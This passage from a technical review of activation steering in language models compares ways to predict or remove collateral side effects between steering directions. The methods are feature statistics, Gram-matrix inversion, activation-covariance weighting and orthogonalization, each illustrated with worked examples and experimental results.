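where Δ_c is the change in the model's next-token scores in passage c, and Δ̄ is the average change. The second is collateral spread, the number of later-layer features that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the next-token scores. A feature that moves 12 others and changes the scores by 3 has a spread of 4.

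Duan predicted both from statistics that need no steering. They include how close the feature's direction is to other features' directions, how often the feature is active, which features are active with it, and which next tokens its direction would directly favor. The reason for expecting these to help is a linear approximation. If g_j is the direction to which later feature j is most sensitive, then adding αd moves that feature by about

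α(g_j · d)

A direction in a crowded part of the dictionary probably overlaps with many such g_j, so it should disturb many features.

The predictions beat baselines that used only how often or how strongly a feature was active, though the advantage was weaker in Gemma. Duan then ranked features left out of the fitting by how clean they were predicted to be, and tested the best and worst on new passages. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean were more stable and had less collateral spread. The benefit was mainly in stability for Pythia and in collateral spread for Llama. In Gemma, it was partial and limited to collateral spread.

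The most predictive statistic varied between models. For instance, crowding mattered most in GPT-2, while direct effects on the next token best predicted collateral spread in Pythia. When the dictionary for Llama had 128,000 features instead of 32,000, the statistics still predicted side effects, but using them to choose features helped less consistently. Anyone using the method would have to refit it for each model and dictionary, which requires steering some features first.

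Both measures also capture behavior only indirectly, since they describe next-token scores and internal features rather than what the model writes. The stability formula ignores signs, so a feature that pushed next-token scores one way in 70% of passages and exactly the opposite way in 30% would get a perfect stability of 1. Duan also computed a signed version, which would give this feature 0.4, but used the unsigned one to choose features.

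### Removing the overlap between directions

Pan and colleagues try to prevent spillover rather than predict it. They steer answers about climate toward four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics toward future generations. They compute the direction for each value as the difference in mean activations between runs with a persona prompt, such as an environmental justice advocate, and runs with a neutral prompt. The four directions overlap heavily, with cosine similarities from 0.54 to 0.87 in Llama-3.2-3B, apparently because they all push answers toward sounding opinionated.

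The Gram matrix G lists these overlaps. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of directions d_i and d_j, which is their cosine similarity if both have length 1. A user's request is a list of weights w, one for each value. Ordinary steering uses these weights unchanged and adds w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … to the activation, which moves it along each direction d_i by (Gw)_i instead of the requested w_i.

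With two directions that overlap by 0.7,

G = [1, 0.7; 0.7, 1]

A request for the first value alone is w = (1, 0). Ordinary steering adds d₁, which moves the activation 1 unit along d₁ and 0.7 along d₂. Pan and colleagues replace the weights with G⁻¹w. The inverse here is

G⁻¹ = [1.96, −1.37; −1.37, 1.96]

so the corrected weights are (1.96, −1.37). The movement along d₁ is 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1, and along d₂ it is 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0. The model gets the requested push along the first direction and none along the second.

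The correction makes the disturbance larger. At an overlap of 0.7, the corrected push has a length of 1/√(1 − 0.7²) = 1.40, compared with 1 for the original. At an overlap of 0.87, its length would be 2.03. The same stretching factor appeared in the earlier case of erasing one of two overlapping features, and it grows without limit as the two directions become parallel.

The correction is exact at the layer where the vector is added, for any weights and any strength, but it doesn't carry over to the text the model generates. In the toy model, the overlap between concision and uncertainty is −0.6. The correction gives weights of 1.56 on concision and 0.94 on uncertainty, so the total push is (1.25, 0) and the uncertainty coordinate doesn't change. But the later layers add half of the first coordinate to the second, so the push becomes (1.25, 0.63) and the uncertainty score rises by 0.63. Without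 the correction, it would have fallen by 0.2. Removing the overlap at one layer therefore makes the collateral change about three times as large and reverses its sign. Only an experiment can show whether real models behave this way.

### Did the answers become more selective?

To measure the result in text, Pan and colleagues asked a model judge whether the steered or the unsteered answer put more emphasis on a given value, with ties counting as half. Their net steering effect is

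NSE = (steered answer's win rate on the target) − (its average win rate on the other values)

On 200 questions, steering Llama-3.2-3B toward one value at a time gave these averages:

| | Target value | Other values | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 55.2% | 49.4% | +5.9 points |
| With G⁻¹ | 56.8% | 42.9% | +14.0 points |

The gain of about 8 points is statistically significant. The correction also helped in Qwen2.5-7B (from 2.5 to 7.2 points) and Llama-3.1-8B (from 1.0 to 3.4), on a set of medical ethics questions (from 2.5 to 14.2), and with the climate values split into twelve (from 6.0 to 17.8).

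In one of their examples, someone asks how to get a landlord to install better insulation, and the engineers steer toward accuracy. The uncorrected answer is about cost savings and property values, while the corrected one suggests checking the attic and walls, taking photographs and measuring how well the insulation works.

Most of the gain in the table comes from the other values, and it isn't a reduction in collateral change as defined here. A win rate of 50% means steering didn't change how much the answers emphasized a value. The other values averaged 49.4% without the correction, which is almost no net change, and 42.9% with it, so the corrected steering made answers emphasize them less than unsteered answers did. Someone who wants social justice to stand out from the other values may welcome this. But a company that wants shorter answers with the same amount of hedging would not want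 its vector to suppress hedging, and a score built like the net steering effect would rise if it did.

Human raters agreed with the judge that the correction made steering more selective, but they saw a stronger effect on the target rather than less emphasis on the other values. On 240 comparisons, they judged that the steered answer put more emphasis on the target in 33% of cases with the correction and 15% without it. For the other values, the figures were 14% and 12%. Ties count against the steered answer, so 50% isn't the neutral point.

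Simply instructing the model to emphasize a value worked about as well, with a net steering effect of 16.9 points, not significantly different from 14.0. The effect depended on the wording, though, and ranged from 12.6 to 29.2 points across three phrasings on a subset of 50 questions. Combining an instruction with corrected steering at half strength reached 27.7 points, and the output was about as fluent as with corrected steering alone.

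The correction can also make steering worse when someone requests two overlapping values. It outperformed ordinary steering for pairs with overlaps up to 0.62 but did worse at 0.76 and 0.87. At 0.87, the net steering effect was 3.5 points with the correction and 15.5 without. The matrix for the climate values suggests why. A request for equal parts technology and future ethics gives social justice a weight of zero, but social justice overlaps strongly with both. To offset that overlap, the correction has to give social justice a coefficient of about −2, the largest of the four in magnitude. This would steer the model strongly against social justice when the user had only left it out of the request.

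Pan and colleagues suggest adding a small constant β to the diagonal of G before inverting it, which shrinks these coefficients and restores some overlap. They haven't tested whether this improves the answers to such requests.

### Weighting directions by how much the model uses them

The Gram matrix protects only the behaviors that someone has built a direction for. Nguyen and colleagues use the model's own activations instead of a list of behaviors. Pan and colleagues describe this method as weighting the change in the activation by the second-moment matrix of activations, one steering direction at a time.

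The second-moment matrix is C = E[hhᵀ], the average over many activations h of the products of their coordinates. It is large along directions that the model uses heavily. Ordinary steering makes the shortest push δ that moves the activation a given distance c along v, which treats a disturbance in every direction as equally costly. A weighted version instead minimizes

δᵀCδ subject to v·δ = c

and its solution is proportional to C⁻¹v. CARE, the method for erasing concepts from image generators, has nearly the same formula, but with a few chosen anchor concepts in place of all the activations.

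Suppose the model uses the first of two coordinates heavily, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the steering vector is (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary steering moves 1 unit along this vector by adding (0.6, 0.8), which has a weighted squared length of 9 × 0.36 + 0.64 = 3.88. The weighted solution, about (0.10, 1.18), also moves 1 unit along the vector, but its weighted squared length is 1.47 because it mostly changes the coordinate that the model uses less.

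This is a sensible way to protect general abilities, and it fits the strong correlation that Nguyen and colleagues found between their measure and benchmark accuracy. But a direction can be important even if it is rarely active. If the activations come from everyday prompts, few of them will involve refusing a dangerous request, so C may give little weight to changes along the refusal direction. The obvious remedy is to include harmful requests and jailbreaks among the prompts used to estimate C, but then researchers again have to decide in advance what to protect.

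### Vectors at right angles that move the same behavior

All these corrections assume that overlap causes much of the collateral change. If so, vectors with no overlap should have little effect on each other's behaviors, and this was true in several experiments.

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim tested steering vectors for personality traits. Ong and colleagues cite the paper as finding that making the vectors orthogonal did not eliminate interference between behaviors.

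Pan and colleagues found a similar case when they also steered with directions from classifiers trained to detect which values a question involves. These directions were nearly orthogonal, with no overlap above 0.21 in Llama-3.2-3B. Their net steering effect was 5.8 points, almost the same as the 5.9 points from the uncorrected persona-based directions, which overlapped heavily.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran a more controlled test. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The features looked well separated by standard measures, since most responded to only one concept. The researchers then steered with the best feature for each concept and used probes at the final layer to see which concepts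 changed.

The selectivity score is the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in all unrelated concepts. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.33 in most settings. If there are eight unrelated concepts, a score of 0.3 means each moved, on average, about 40% as much as the intended one. A few features were much more selective. The usual measures of separation hadn't predicted the widespread interference.

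When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. They conclude that the features act on separate parts of the activation space, even though each one affects several concepts. The simplest exposure mapping, which adds the separate effects, therefore predicted combinations well here. But they tested small models on simple sentences and measured the results with probes rather than in generated text, so larger interactions could appear in other settings.

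Two orthogonal steering vectors can change the same behavior. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a later layer reads a third behavior along (0.7, 0.7). A unit step along either vector raises that behavior by 0.7, even though the vectors' cosine similarity is 0. The effect depends on how each vector lines up with the direction the later layer reads, not on the angle between the vectors. Ong and colleagues' forecast is an attempt to estimate that alignment, while orthogonalizing the steering vectors does not account for it.

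*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* gives an example from a larger model. Its vectors for tool use and for willingness to take risks come from the same layer and sparse autoencoder, and they are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.017. Both reduced how often the agent asked the user a question, by 0.60 and 0.51 standard deviations respectively. But only the tool-use vector led the agent to take other actions instead, mostly web searches. With the risk vector, the agent made no tool calls in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering, so part of the shared effect may be a general breakdown in the agent's behavior.

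The study concludes that all five of its vectors act mainly on a single axis. This conclusion needs some caution because two of the study's scores are exact opposites. The autonomy score is 1 if the agent never asks the user a question and 0 if it does, and the deference score is the reverse.

The probes for risk and tool use were almost equally accurate, with R² values of 0.795 and 0.792, but only one of the vectors redirected the agent. Probe accuracy therefore did not predict this difference. Any forecast based on probes has the same limitation, because a direction can detect a behavior very well and still have little to do with producing it.
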